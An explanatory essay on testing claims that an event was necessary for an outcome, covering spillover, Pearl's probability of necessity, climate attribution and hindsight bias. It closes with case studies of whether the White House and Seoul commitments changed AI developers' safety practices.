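The accident may still have been necessary for other outcomes. Without it, utilities might have placed a few more orders in the early 1980s, or returned to nuclear power when demand recovered. It may also have contributed to the abandonment of projects already under way. Utilities eventually cancelled all 41 reactors ordered from 1974 to 1978, and the order figures alone can't show how many they would have kept without the accident. To estimate that number, a historian would need the utilities' forecasts and budgets from before March 1979, and evidence of how much the new safety rules added to their costs. The claim that the accident ended nuclear construction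 combines these possible effects with the claim about orders, which the figures contradict.

### Cases that watch one another

Reactor orders in other countries after 1979 don't show what American orders would have been without the Three Mile Island accident. Those countries had no accident that year, but their governments and voters heard about the American one. Sweden, for example, held a referendum on the future of nuclear power in March 1980, largely because of it.

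Spillover, in which an event in one case affects the outcome in another, can produce false counterexamples to a claim of necessity. Suppose a council reads about a fatal crash in the next town and installs lights at its own crossroads. In a two-by-two table of crashes and lights, the council's town appears as one that got lights without a crash, although it would not have got them without the crash next door.

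Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. The study of Proposition 99 measured cigarette sales, and one of the five states in the synthetic California was neighbouring Nevada. If smokers crossed the border to avoid California's higher cigarette tax, sales fell in California and rose in Nevada, which widened the gap between California and the synthetic California even if nobody smoked less.

Cases that copy one another also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. In the 1880s, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in hundreds of societies, Francis Galton asked how many of them had developed their customs independently. In the earlier example, the probability that crashes are necessary rose to 97 per cent with five towns that had both a crash and new lights. If four of the councils had copied the first, the five towns would count as one case,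 and the probability would be only 67 per cent.

Barrington Moore's comparison of England with Germany, Japan, Russia and China has the same problem, by his own account. In a passage that Fearon quotes, Moore writes that Germany and Japan could scarcely have taken their reactionary path if England had not modernised first, and that communism would have been entirely different without both earlier experiences. If he is right, the later countries were partly reacting to England, so they are not independent tests of what happens to a country that keeps its peasantry.

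Researchers can reduce the problem by leaving out the cases most exposed to the event, such as its neighbours, or by treating a group of imitators as one case. But neighbours are often the most similar cases available, and removing them doesn't help when everyone has heard the news. For Three Mile Island, the safest comparison is with the American reactor orders of 1975 to 1978, which came too early to be influenced by the accident.

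## Putting a probability on necessity

Among the hundred invented towns, 7.5 per cent of those without a fatal crash got traffic lights. If the towns are comparable and a crash never stops a council from installing lights, the probability that the crash was necessary for the lights in the residents' own town is 87.5 per cent. This is lower than the 92.5 per cent of towns without a crash that got no lights, because the residents' town did get lights. Towns that were going to install lights anyway make up a larger share of the towns with lights than of all towns.

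The quantity behind this calculation is the probability of necessity (PN), which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 1999. It is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the event, given that both occurred. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) work out how much can be learned about PN from ordinary data.

### Necessity, sufficiency and the average effect

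Suppose a man fires a gun in a public place that looks deserted, and the bullet hits somebody a kilometre away. The victim would be unhurt without the shot, so the probability of necessity (PN) is very close to 1. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to distinguish PN from the probability of sufficiency (PS), which is the probability that the outcome would have occurred if the event had, given that neither did. PS is close to zero here because a shot fired in such a place hardly ever hits anyone.

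A court trying the gunman needs the probability of necessity (PN). In *Probabilities of Causation of Climate Changes*, Hannart and Naveau (2020) contrast a judge, who looks back at an event, with a planner, who wants to prevent it from happening again and usually has more use for the probability of sufficiency (PS). Anyone who asks whether the assassination at Sarajevo was necessary for the war is looking back, like the judge, and so needs PN.

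Most statistical studies instead estimate an average effect, which is how much more often the outcome happens with the event than without it. Jones and Olken's estimate of 13 percentage points for assassinated autocrats is an example. Suppose that 18 per cent of countries moved towards democracy after a successful attempt and 5 per cent after a failed one. Then at least 72 per cent of the countries that moved after an assassination would not have done so if the assassin had missed. If the rates were 43 and 30 per cent, the average effect would be the same, but that minimum would fall to 30 per cent.

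Yamamoto (2010), in *Understanding the Past*, observes that political scientists often ask whether a past outcome would have happened without a particular cause, for example whether the countries that became democracies from the 1970s onwards would have done so without modernising first. The usual quantitative methods do not answer questions of this kind.

### Bounds from comparable cases

Suppose ten villages on a river flooded one winter and twenty did not. Within five years, six of the flooded villages and three of the unflooded ones had built embankments. The residents of one of the six want to know whether their village would have built one without the flood.

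Assume for now that the flood is unconfounded, meaning that the flooded villages would otherwise have built embankments at the same rate as the dry ones, 15 per cent. On average, then, 1.5 of the ten flooded villages would have built one anyway. Nobody can observe which ones. If they are all among the six that built, the other 4.5 needed the flood, and PN is 4.5 / 6, or 0.75. But a flood can also leave a village unable to pay for an embankment it had planned. If that happened to all 1.5, they are among the four that didn't build, so all six that did build needed the flood, and PN is 1.

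Tian and Pearl give the general formulas, in which x is the event and y the outcome:

Lower bound = the larger of 0 and [P(y | x) − P(y | not x)] / P(y | x)

Upper bound = the smaller of 1 and P(not y | not x) / P(y | x)

For the villages, the lower bound is (0.6 − 0.15) / 0.6 = 0.75. The second formula gives 0.85 / 0.6 = 1.42, so the upper bound is 1. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions. The same formulas give the range from 0.5 to 1 for Ann, the schoolgirl who took the medicine.

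The upper bound falls below 1 only when the outcome is common. If eight of ten flooded villages had built embankments and ten of twenty dry ones, five of the flooded villages would have built without the flood. At most two of those five could be among the flooded villages that didn't build, so three to five of the eight builders would have built without the flood, and PN would lie between 0.375 and 0.625. An average effect of zero can leave PN completely undetermined. If three villages in ten had built in both groups, PN could be anything from 0 to 1, because the flood might have prompted three villages to build and ruined three others that would otherwise have built.

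The lower bound is the exact value if the event never prevents the outcome, an assumption called monotonicity. For the villages, this means that the flood did not stop any village from building an embankment. PN is then exactly 0.75 and PS is 0.45 / 0.85, or 0.53, while the average effect is 45 percentage points. Monotonicity is often doubtful in politics, since a failed coup might speed up reform in one country and end it in another. But an analyst who rejects it can still use 0.75 as a minimum for PN.

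Courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure to a product more than doubled the risk of harm. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is cautious. Without confounding, doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity (PN) of at least one half, but PN can exceed one half even when the risk rises by less.

The formulas also treat the rates as exact, but thirty villages are too few to estimate them exactly. If the true rate in dry villages were 30 per cent, a sample of twenty would still have about a one in nine chance of containing three or fewer embankments, and the lower bound would drop to 0.5. The formulas are also limited to yes-or-no outcomes. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the bounds to outcomes with ordered grades, which would suit asking whether an event was necessary for a local, continental or world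 war.

### Confounding

Low-lying villages flood more often than villages on high ground, and they are also more likely to build embankments whether or not they have just flooded. The building rate among dry villages therefore understates how many of the flooded ones would have built anyway. If the true figure was four in ten rather than 15 per cent, then with the same observed rates only two of the six needed the flood, and under monotonicity PN is one third instead of 0.75.

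Under monotonicity, Tian and Pearl's general formula simplifies to

PN = 1 − b / P(y | x)

where b is the baseline, the rate at which the cases that had the event would have had the outcome without it. If there is no confounding, b equals the rate in the other cases. Otherwise it has to come from somewhere else. Tian and Pearl show that if an analyst has only observed cases and knows nothing about the confounding, PN can be anything from 0 to 1, even with monotonicity.

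Confounding can also hide a cause. In their invented lawsuit, Mr A's family blames a drug for his death. In the manufacturer's experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which seems to make PN only 0.125. But Mr A chose to take the drug, and a survey of patients who chose for themselves found 2 deaths among 1,000 users and 28 among 1,000 non-users. At the experiment's rate of 14 deaths in 1,000 without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so neither of the two users who died would have died without the drug, and PN is 1. Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, but the example shows that an experiment and a survey together can settle a question that neither could settle alone.

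Political historians rarely have an experiment to combine with their records. Yamamoto shows that an instrumental variable can sometimes replace the experiment. An instrumental variable affects the outcome only by affecting whether the event happens, as when a lottery decides which patients are offered a drug. The resulting estimate covers only cases in which the lottery changed whether the patient took the drug.

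### Attributing a heatwave

Climate scientists can produce the baseline themselves. They run a climate model many times with the greenhouse gases that people have emitted and many times without them, then compare how often a given extreme occurs. If its probability is p1 with the emissions and p0 without them, the fraction of attributable risk is

FAR = 1 − p0 / p1

This is the lower bound for the villages in different notation. Hannart and colleagues argue that it equals PN for many weather events because the weather in the model has no influence on emissions, which rules out confounding, and because it is physically implausible that emissions would prevent a heatwave that would otherwise have happened.

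Hannart and colleagues apply this approach to the European heatwave of 2003, which they define as a summer at least 1.6°C above average. Simulations suggested that such a summer would come once in 100 to 1,000 years with human influence and once in 350 to 2,500 years without it. As an illustration, they chose 125 and 1,250 years from these ranges, which gives a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.9 and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of only 0.0072. On these figures, emissions were very probably necessary for the heatwave but far from sufficient to guarantee one in that particular year. Choosing 500 and 1,000 years, which are also within the ranges, would lower the PN to 0.5. The original study of the heatwave claimed only that human influence very likely accounted for more than half of the risk.

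The answer also depends on how one defines the event. If the event is at least one such summer in 200 years, PN and PS are both about 0.8, assuming, unrealistically, that the climate stayed the same throughout. Over a much longer period, such a summer would be almost certain with or without the emissions, so PN would approach zero.

Recent heatwaves have produced far larger ratios. In June 2026, the research group World Weather Attribution found that the month's heat in Europe was 200 times more likely than it would have been 20 years earlier, as St. John (2026) reported for the Associated Press. On the same assumptions, PN is 0.995 for the warming of those 20 years, not for human influence as a whole.

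Carbon Brief's regularly updated map, *Mapped* (2017), now covers studies of almost 1,000 weather events and trends. According to Hannart and colleagues, researchers typically have between 10 and 100 runs of a model, too few to count events that happen once in a thousand years, and every model simplifies the real climate. A historian of 1914 has no model of Europe at all. Also, emissions in a simulation do not depend on the weather, whereas political events usually depend on their surroundings, because plotters and voters respond to the same tensions that might produce the outcome anyway.

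### All or nothing

Some scholars doubt that it makes sense to assign a probability to a single past case. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, quotes a 2008 article in which Mahoney argues that once a case is over, the real probability of its outcome is 1 or 0, and that any fraction someone gave beforehand was subjective. Dunning calls this the "inevitability framework". He objects that commanders who review a successful mission sensibly ask whether they had a good plan or were lucky. He also thinks research should find out whether an outcome was inevitable instead of assuming the answer.

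Goertz and Levy build their framework on necessary conditions but also accept probabilistic claims of necessity. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, who contributed to the volume Goertz and Levy edited, want scholars to move beyond the language of necessary and sufficient conditions. They had argued that economic decline made it likely that the Soviet Union would retreat from its rivalry with the West. Robert English replied that decline was necessary but not sufficient, and that Mikhail Gorbachev and the reformers' ideas were essential too. Brooks and Wohlforth answer that all sides agree that economic pressure and ideas were both necessary and that neither was sufficient, so these terms cannot describe the disagreement. They also complain that English calls other Soviet responses possible without saying how probable they were.

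PN is a good way to express this disagreement. Suppose Gorbachev was almost certain to retreat. If another Soviet leader facing the same decline would have had a 70 per cent chance of doing so, the probability that Gorbachev was necessary is about 0.3. If the chance was 20 per cent, it is about 0.8. English favours a low chance for another leader, pointing out that hard-liners resisted Gorbachev's arms cuts for years and that a former deputy chief of the General Staff later described proposals to continue the arms race more cheaply. Brooks and Wohlforth favour a high chance, because most hard-liners eventually went along with the retreat and never produced a general alternative. Their acquiescence is fairly weak evidence because, as Saunders argued about Democrats and Iraq, people who accept a leader's policy might never have started it themselves.

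Mahoney's view that a finished case has no probability between 0 and 1 is compatible with putting a probability on necessity. In Pearl's models, unknown background conditions determine what would happen in each case, and the probability measures the analyst's ignorance of them. Someone can believe that the flood either was or was not necessary in a particular village and still put the probability that it was at 0.75. Arriving at a number is harder. Brooks and Wohlforth say only that the odds were "heavily stacked" against the status quo.

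### Forecasts from before the event

One possible source is a forecast recorded before the event. Suppose that in January an insurer estimated a 20 per cent chance that one village would get an embankment within five years, and the village flooded in February. The insurer was judging this particular village, including its low ground, so the forecast accounts for any confounding the insurer knew about. It also allows for substitute events, meaning other events that would have led to an embankment if the February flood had not happened, such as another flood two winters later.

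But the forecast is not yet the baseline, because it includes the possibility of the February flood. If F is the forecast and q is the chance that the insurer gave to a flood that winter, then

F = q × P(y | x) + (1 − q) × b

Suppose the chance of an embankment after a flood is 60 per cent. If the insurer gave the flood a 5 per cent chance, b is about 0.18, and PN under monotonicity is 0.70. If the insurer gave it a 30 per cent chance, the possibility of a flood accounted for most of the forecast, so b is only about 0.03 and PN is 0.95. A forecast can therefore replace the baseline only if the event came as a surprise. A conditional forecast, which gives the chance of an embankment if there is no flood that winter, avoids this problem.

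Later news can make even a good forecast useless as a baseline. If the government offered in March, for reasons unrelated to the flood, to pay for embankments along the whole river, the village's chances without the flood were much better than the insurer could have known in January. The event can also reveal something forecasters missed. If the flood showed that the village was lower than the maps showed, its engineers may have known this and already been planning an embankment, in which case the insurer's 20 per cent would be too low.

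A single forecast is also hard to check. The insurer's 20 per cent deserves trust if about a fifth of the events the insurer gave that chance happened, but few historical forecasters left enough predictions to test. The forecast must also concern the right outcome and period. An American utility's 1978 forecast of electricity demand is only indirect evidence of how many reactors the utility would have ordered without the accident at Three Mile Island. A historian of the First World War would want to know what chance informed people gave, on 27 June 1914, to a general war by the end of the year. Diplomats wrote that war was likely or remote, and a historian who turns those words into percentages supplies much of the baseline herself.

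## Biases in judging what would have happened

A historian who turns a diplomat's "remote" into 10 per cent is making a judgement about a history that nobody observed. The other tests of necessity also depend on such judgements, such as whether President Gore would have invaded Iraq, how likely a letter would have been if the council had already planned its traffic lights, and which dry villages resemble the one that flooded. Psychologists have found two opposite biases in these judgements. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was likelier than it seemed beforehand, but if they picture an alternative in detail, they tend to overestimate how likely it was.

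### Remembering a forecast after the event

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overrate how likely an outcome was once it has happened. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) gave an early demonstration in *I Knew It Would Happen*, a report that a psychology journal published the following year. In February 1972, just before President Nixon's visit to China, they asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once. Students also judged fifteen possible outcomes of his visit to the Soviet Union that May. Nobody told them that there would be a second questionnaire.

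After the visits, nearly 120 of the students tried to write down the same probabilities again. If they had forgotten one, they gave the figure they thought they would have chosen at the time. They then marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

About three quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the outcomes they believed had happened. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months. Only 57 per cent generally made the opposite error of remembering too low a probability for things that had not happened, which could easily be chance. According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, a student who had originally given an outcome 50 per cent typically remembered about 73 per cent if she believed it had happened and about 39 per cent if she believed it had not.

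Fischhoff and Beyth tested memory because raising a probability after the event is not always a mistake. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back, and gets two of each colour. The chance that the next ball is blue seems to be 50 per cent. If it is blue, the urn probably contains more blue than red, so the chance was probably higher than it seemed (about 57 per cent, if every mixture was equally likely at the start). Similarly, the outbreak of war in 1914 is some evidence that Europe was more dangerous than people had thought. But if a student wrote 30 per cent in February and later remembers writing a higher figure, the memory is wrong, whatever Nixon did afterwards.

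An earlier experiment by Fischhoff is closer to what historians do. He told people how an episode had ended and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their answers were more like those of people who knew the ending than those of people who did not. A historian who tries to ignore the outcome will therefore probably fail.

Later research supports the main result. A review by Blank and colleagues describes a 1977 study in which Fischhoff found the same distortion for general knowledge. After learning that the story of Aladdin came from Persia and not China, people remembered having been surer of the answer than they had been. Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward And Forward*, credit the Nixon study and another of Fischhoff's papers with starting the scientific study of hindsight bias. There is less evidence here about professionals. The CIA's Center for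 the Study of Intelligence remarks that the finding fits the experience of intelligence analysts, who rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and some of those analysts may have had good reasons not to look surprised.

Hindsight can distort a claim of necessity in either direction. If a historian sees the war of 1914 as bound to happen, she will overrate the chance of war without the assassination and so underrate how necessary the assassination was. But as Lebow points out, tracing the path that led to a known outcome also makes people less sensitive to other paths. A historian who has spent years studying how the assassination led to war may forget the other crises that could have started one, and so overrate how necessary the assassination was.

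### Spelling out the alternatives

One way to reduce hindsight bias is to describe in detail what else could have happened. Lebow acknowledges that this uses one bias to counter another, because people tend to overestimate the likelihood of vivid scenarios. In an experiment he cites, people who read about possible later lives of psychotherapy patients thought those lives more likely than people who had not read about them did. The effect remained even after the researchers told everyone that the stories were hypothetical.

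Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the remedy on foreign policy experts. They asked one group how inevitable the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis had been. A second group answered the same questions after reading about three points at which the crisis might have gone differently. A third group also read three arguments for why each of these points was plausible. The experts who read about the turning points saw the outcome as less inevitable.

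Another of their experiments changed only the wording of the question. Experts said when some peaceful end to the crisis had become inevitable, and when all the more violent endings had become impossible. Logically, these are the same moment. But the experts saw substantially more room for a different outcome when asked about the violent endings, even though they answered the two questions almost side by side.

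Nobody knows how close the crisis came to war, so neither experiment shows which answers were more accurate. Suppose an expert gives war a 10 per cent chance. When asked about four separate routes to war, such as an American air strike or a clash at sea, she gives them 6, 5, 4 and 3 per cent. If no two of these routes could have happened together, her figures add up to an 18 per cent chance of war, which contradicts her first answer. She may have overlooked some of the routes when she said 10, in which case 18 is the better figure. Or each route may have seemed more likely merely because somebody described it, in which case a long enough list could push her total past 100 per cent.

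Vivid detail can mislead someone testing whether an event was necessary, in either direction. A vivid account of how peace might have lasted past July 1914 makes the assassination of Franz Ferdinand look indispensable, while an equally vivid account of a Balkan crisis that autumn makes it look like one of several possible triggers for war. An analyst who writes only one of these accounts will probably find it convincing.

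### What experts are unwilling to imagine

Experts also differ in which alternatives they will accept. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that experts committed to a covering law, a general rule from which a historical outcome is supposed to follow, were more likely to reject "close-call" counterfactuals, in which history only just missed a very different course. So were experts who generally prefer settled explanations. For example, someone who believes that nuclear deterrence reliably prevents war between nuclear powers already has an explanation for the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis, and a scenario in which deterrence nearly failed threatens that explanation.

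Lebow describes a survey in which the international relations specialists with the most faith in theories were also the most likely to say that history would have returned to its course after an interruption. In effect, they were saying that a substitute event would have led to the same outcome. For example, another crisis would have started the First World War if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived, or another Soviet reformer would have won if the first had lost.

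These are correlations, and rejecting a counterfactual is not in itself a bias. If deterrence is as reliable as its supporters believe, they are right to doubt the close calls. Whether such doubt is justified depends on how well supported the theory was before anyone knew the outcome. Lebow complains that various scholars came to describe the peaceful end of the Cold War as nearly inevitable according to their theories, although none of the theories had predicted it. A theory with that record is little reason to dismiss a counterfactual in which the Cold War ended differently.

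### Counterfactuals of convenience

People can also choose a counterfactual because they like its conclusion. Levy, who warns against such "counterfactuals of convenience", notes that political leaders often defend a policy by describing the disaster that any other policy would have brought. They also use counterfactuals to distance themselves from failures. In December 2006, four years after voting in the Senate to authorise force against Iraq, Hillary Clinton said that she would not have voted that way "if we knew then what we know now". This may well be true, but her counterfactual changes the information and not her judgement, so the blame falls on the intelligence. It doesn't address her critics' question of whether she should have voted against authorisation on what was known in 2002, as twenty-three senators did.

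Groups can also favor counterfactuals that suit them. Lebow observes that people usually judge the Allied victory in the First World War to be good by comparing it with a Europe under German domination. He argues that the victory was a disaster for Polish Jews, because if Germany had won there would almost certainly have been no Hitler and no Holocaust. Both comparisons may be accurate and made in good faith, but they differ in which consequences they include and how far they extend. Anyone assessing such a verdict can ask whether it came from the counterfactual or whether the counterfactual was chosen to support it.

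After the missile crisis, former officials and many scholars said that Khrushchev would never have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been firmer at the Bay of Pigs and in Berlin. Lebow says there was no evidence for this, but it became conventional wisdom and influenced later decisions, including the American intervention in Vietnam. The belief was useful to anyone who already favoured firmness. A speaker's motive for making a counterfactual claim is a reason to check it, but the claim may still be true.

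### Asking a language model

A historian could ask a language model, which has no career to protect and so might avoid some of these biases. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policies whose effects social scientists had already measured. The models were right 79.6 per cent of the time, but that figure includes easy yes-or-no questions. When they had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, they were right 69.3 per cent of the time. Judgements about a single historical event can't be marked right or wrong in this way, because there are no measured effects to check them against.

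One of the hardest cases was a famous study of day-care centres that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because the fine turned an obligation into something they could pay for. The models got this effect right in only 39 per cent of trials. Asking them to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on policies with unsurprising effects, but by only 13.8 points on policies with counterintuitive effects.

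The models were also easy to mislead. When He told them falsely that analysts agreed the policy had had no effect, accuracy on the three-way questions fell from 72 to 34.2 per cent, about the same as guessing. Asking the same question ten times and taking the majority answer hardly helped, because a model tended to repeat the same mistake, so ten matching answers from one model are little better as evidence than one.

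This evidence has limits. The best of the four models answered 94.3 per cent of the three-way questions correctly and the worst 51.7 per cent, so not all models share the weakness, and developers have since released newer ones. He decided which findings counted as surprising, and the three people who checked his classification agreed with one another only moderately. The policies also had measured average effects, whereas a claim about Sarajevo concerns one case.

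*The Illusion of What If* (2026), another study of language models, uses marking rules that would also suit human authors. It limits an answer's average score to 6 if the answer states conclusions without explaining how they would come about, and to 8 if it is overconfident about speculative developments. Fluency and length alone do not earn high marks.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to write down the claim, and what evidence would count against it, before looking at the evidence. *Hindsight bias*, a forum post about this research, recommends written predictions and quotes Fischhoff's warning that people who underestimate the surprises of the past subject their ideas to "inordinately weak tests". A historian can no longer predict the First World War, but she can write down what she expects to find in an archive before she opens it. The Nixon study supports this only indirectly,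 because it shows that memory is a poor substitute for a written record but not that historians who keep such records reach better conclusions.

Levy also asks analysts to test a counterfactual against its rivals. For example, a firmer Kennedy might have deterred Khrushchev from sending missiles to Cuba if Khrushchev sent them because he thought Kennedy was weak, but might have alarmed him further if he sent them because he feared an American invasion of the island. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era favoured the second account, suggesting that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve and had kept the shipment secret because he expected the American navy to stop it. An analyst who considered only the first account would have had little reason to ask about the secrecy.

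Detail makes an account more persuasive, so competing accounts need equal detail. The expert who described four routes to war should also describe several routes to peace, then adjust her probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent. This stops her from raising one outcome's chances without lowering another's, though it doesn't make her probabilities accurate.

Opponents can also agree in advance on what evidence would decide between them. Historians disagree, for example, about whether there was an American plot behind the war of 1898. If they had agreed beforehand on how to interpret silence in the leaders' diaries, neither side could have chosen the interpretation that suited its position. The argument for this safeguard is based on that reasoning, not on experiments with historians, and the safeguard works only if both sides can name evidence that would change their minds.

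An analyst should judge the antecedent and the consequent of a counterfactual separately. Suppose a historian thinks there was a 70 per cent chance that Princip would fail and, if he did, a 40 per cent chance that peace would last to the end of 1914. The chance that he fails and peace lasts is 28 per cent, but only the 40 per cent bears on whether the assassination was necessary. Someone who judges both together can easily come to think peace was likely because the missed shot is easy to picture. Separating the questions also makes it easier to see where experts disagree. Two experts may both accept that Princip could have missed, while one thinks another crisis would have started the war by Christmas.

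## Testing whether a safety commitment changed AI developers' behaviour

Suppose a restaurant chain promises in January to stop using eggs from caged hens, and by December all its eggs are free-range. The chain has kept its promise, but it changed its behaviour only if it was using caged eggs in January. The promise was necessary for that change only if the chain would otherwise have continued using them, which would be doubtful if a legal ban was coming in the summer or if rival chains had switched without promising anything.

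AI developers have made many public promises about how they will test, protect, release or stop developing their models. Outside assessments of these safety commitments mostly measure whether developers did what they promised. Researchers also need a record of what a developer did before the commitment to tell whether its behaviour changed, and an estimate of what it would have done without the commitment to tell whether the commitment was necessary.

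### The White House commitments

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies' promises included having people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model.

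Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

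These scores are an imperfect measure even of compliance. Companies never promised to publish their security practices, and some details could help a thief, so a company with a zero for weight security may simply have kept its practices secret. Other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies passed the indicator for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, and companies that made no audio or images passed most of the watermarking indicators without doing anything.

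The scores can't show what the commitments caused, since a company gets the same point whether it started a practice because of its promise or had followed it for years. Wang and colleagues' automated searches looked for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. All 16 companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, because a company that sells a product has good reason to describe its abilities.

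The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, against 44.6 per cent for those that signed in September. Both groups signed more than 15 months before the scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, so the difference does not show that signing early raised scores.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also scored much higher than the rest, averaging 74.4 per cent against 40.7. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the forum five days after the White House announcement, so they must have been planning it while they negotiated with the White House. If the negotiations prompted the forum, some of its later work counts as an effect of the commitments. But if the companies would have set it up anyway, the forum is a rival explanation for their high scores.

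Estimating the effect would require scores for the same 30 indicators in June 2023, and scores for comparable developers that never signed. Suppose the signatories had risen from 30 to 52 per cent, while the others had risen from 20 to 32. The others' rise suggests that 12 of the signatories' 22 points would have come anyway, and that the commitments produced the remaining 10. This estimate assumes that, without the commitments, both groups would have improved by the same number of points. The estimate is doubtful if companies sign when they are already planning to improve, or if non-signatories copy what signatories do.

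Apple is the closest to a non-signatory in the data, because it signed only five months before the cut-off. Its low score might reflect its late signing, its late start in generative AI, or both. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did within six months of making a commitment, partly so that outsiders can judge whether their behaviour changed.

On this evidence, the White House commitments were probably not necessary for most of the actions that earned points. A reasonable guess is that a company that took one of these actions had about a 20 per cent chance of not doing so without the commitments. This estimate deserves little confidence, and anything from 5 to 50 per cent is defensible. Company plans and budgets from the spring of 2023 would be the most useful evidence for improving it. If they showed that a company rejected a scheme for rewarding outside testers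 that April and approved it in August, the commitments would look much more important, at least for that scheme.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

The commitments that 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are easier to test, because keeping them produces a dated document. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies voluntarily agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the threshold. They also agreed to publish a safety framework setting all this out before the next summit, in Paris. The ITU, a United Nations agency, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025 in its *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

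The claim to test is that most of the companies that published their first framework between the Seoul summit and the commitments' deadline would not have published one by then without the commitments.

| Developer | Joined the Seoul commitments | First framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 17 May 2024 |
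| Naver | May 2024 | June 2024 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| xAI | May 2024 | February 2025 (draft) |
| IBM, Samsung | May 2024 | Related documents only |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | May 2024 | None |
| Magic | Later | July 2024 |
| Nvidia | Later | 2025 |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | Later | None |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | Did not join | None |

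METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a list of the signatories' policies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its latest full survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on evidence up to June 2026, identifies no others. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework.

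Three of the twelve frameworks predate the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there cannot have caused them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, says the commitments instead drew on the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. An OpenAI vice-president welcomed the commitments as a way of spreading practices like her company's own framework, according to The Media Leader's *Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI agree on AI safety commitments*. Google DeepMind's case is less clear because it published its framework only four days before the summit. The date was known in advance, so the prospect of the summit, though not the commitment made there, may have hurried publication.

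Of the 13 remaining original signatories, seven published by the deadline, if xAI's draft counts, and six did not, so signing was not enough to ensure publication on time. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 eventual signatories failed to publish, including all three Chinese ones.

Neither of the two non-signatories in the table, Alibaba and DeepSeek, published a framework. This is weak support for the claim because both are Chinese, and the Chinese companies that signed published nothing either. Alibaba and DeepSeek might therefore have behaved the same way if they had signed. They are also an imperfect comparison because Singer (2025) found that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, made promises much like those of Western companies. Finally, two cases are too few. If a quarter of such companies published frameworks without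 being asked, there would still be a 56 per cent chance that neither of these two had.

The months before the summit are a better baseline. Three of the 16 original signatories published frameworks in the eight months from September 2023. If companies had kept imitating one another at that rate, about three more would have published by the deadline, rather than the seven that did. On that assumption, the probability that the Seoul commitments were necessary for any given one of the seven to publish is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. The true figure is probably higher, because the first three companies were presumably the keenest and the rest would have been slower.

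The dates also suggest that the commitments led the companies to publish. Six of the seven published in early February 2025, just before the summit in Paris. Imitation would have spread the frameworks over the whole period, whereas a deadline explains why so many appeared together. The British government had already asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit on AI safety in November 2023. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft described their practices, but none of them issued a framework with thresholds of this kind until after Seoul.

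### What the companies wrote about their promise

Some companies mentioned the Seoul commitments when they published their safety frameworks. Meta (2025) described its framework as "in line with the commitment" it had made in Seoul, and Amazon described its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* as consistent with its endorsement of the same commitments. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* naturally concluded that Meta had not published entirely at its own discretion.

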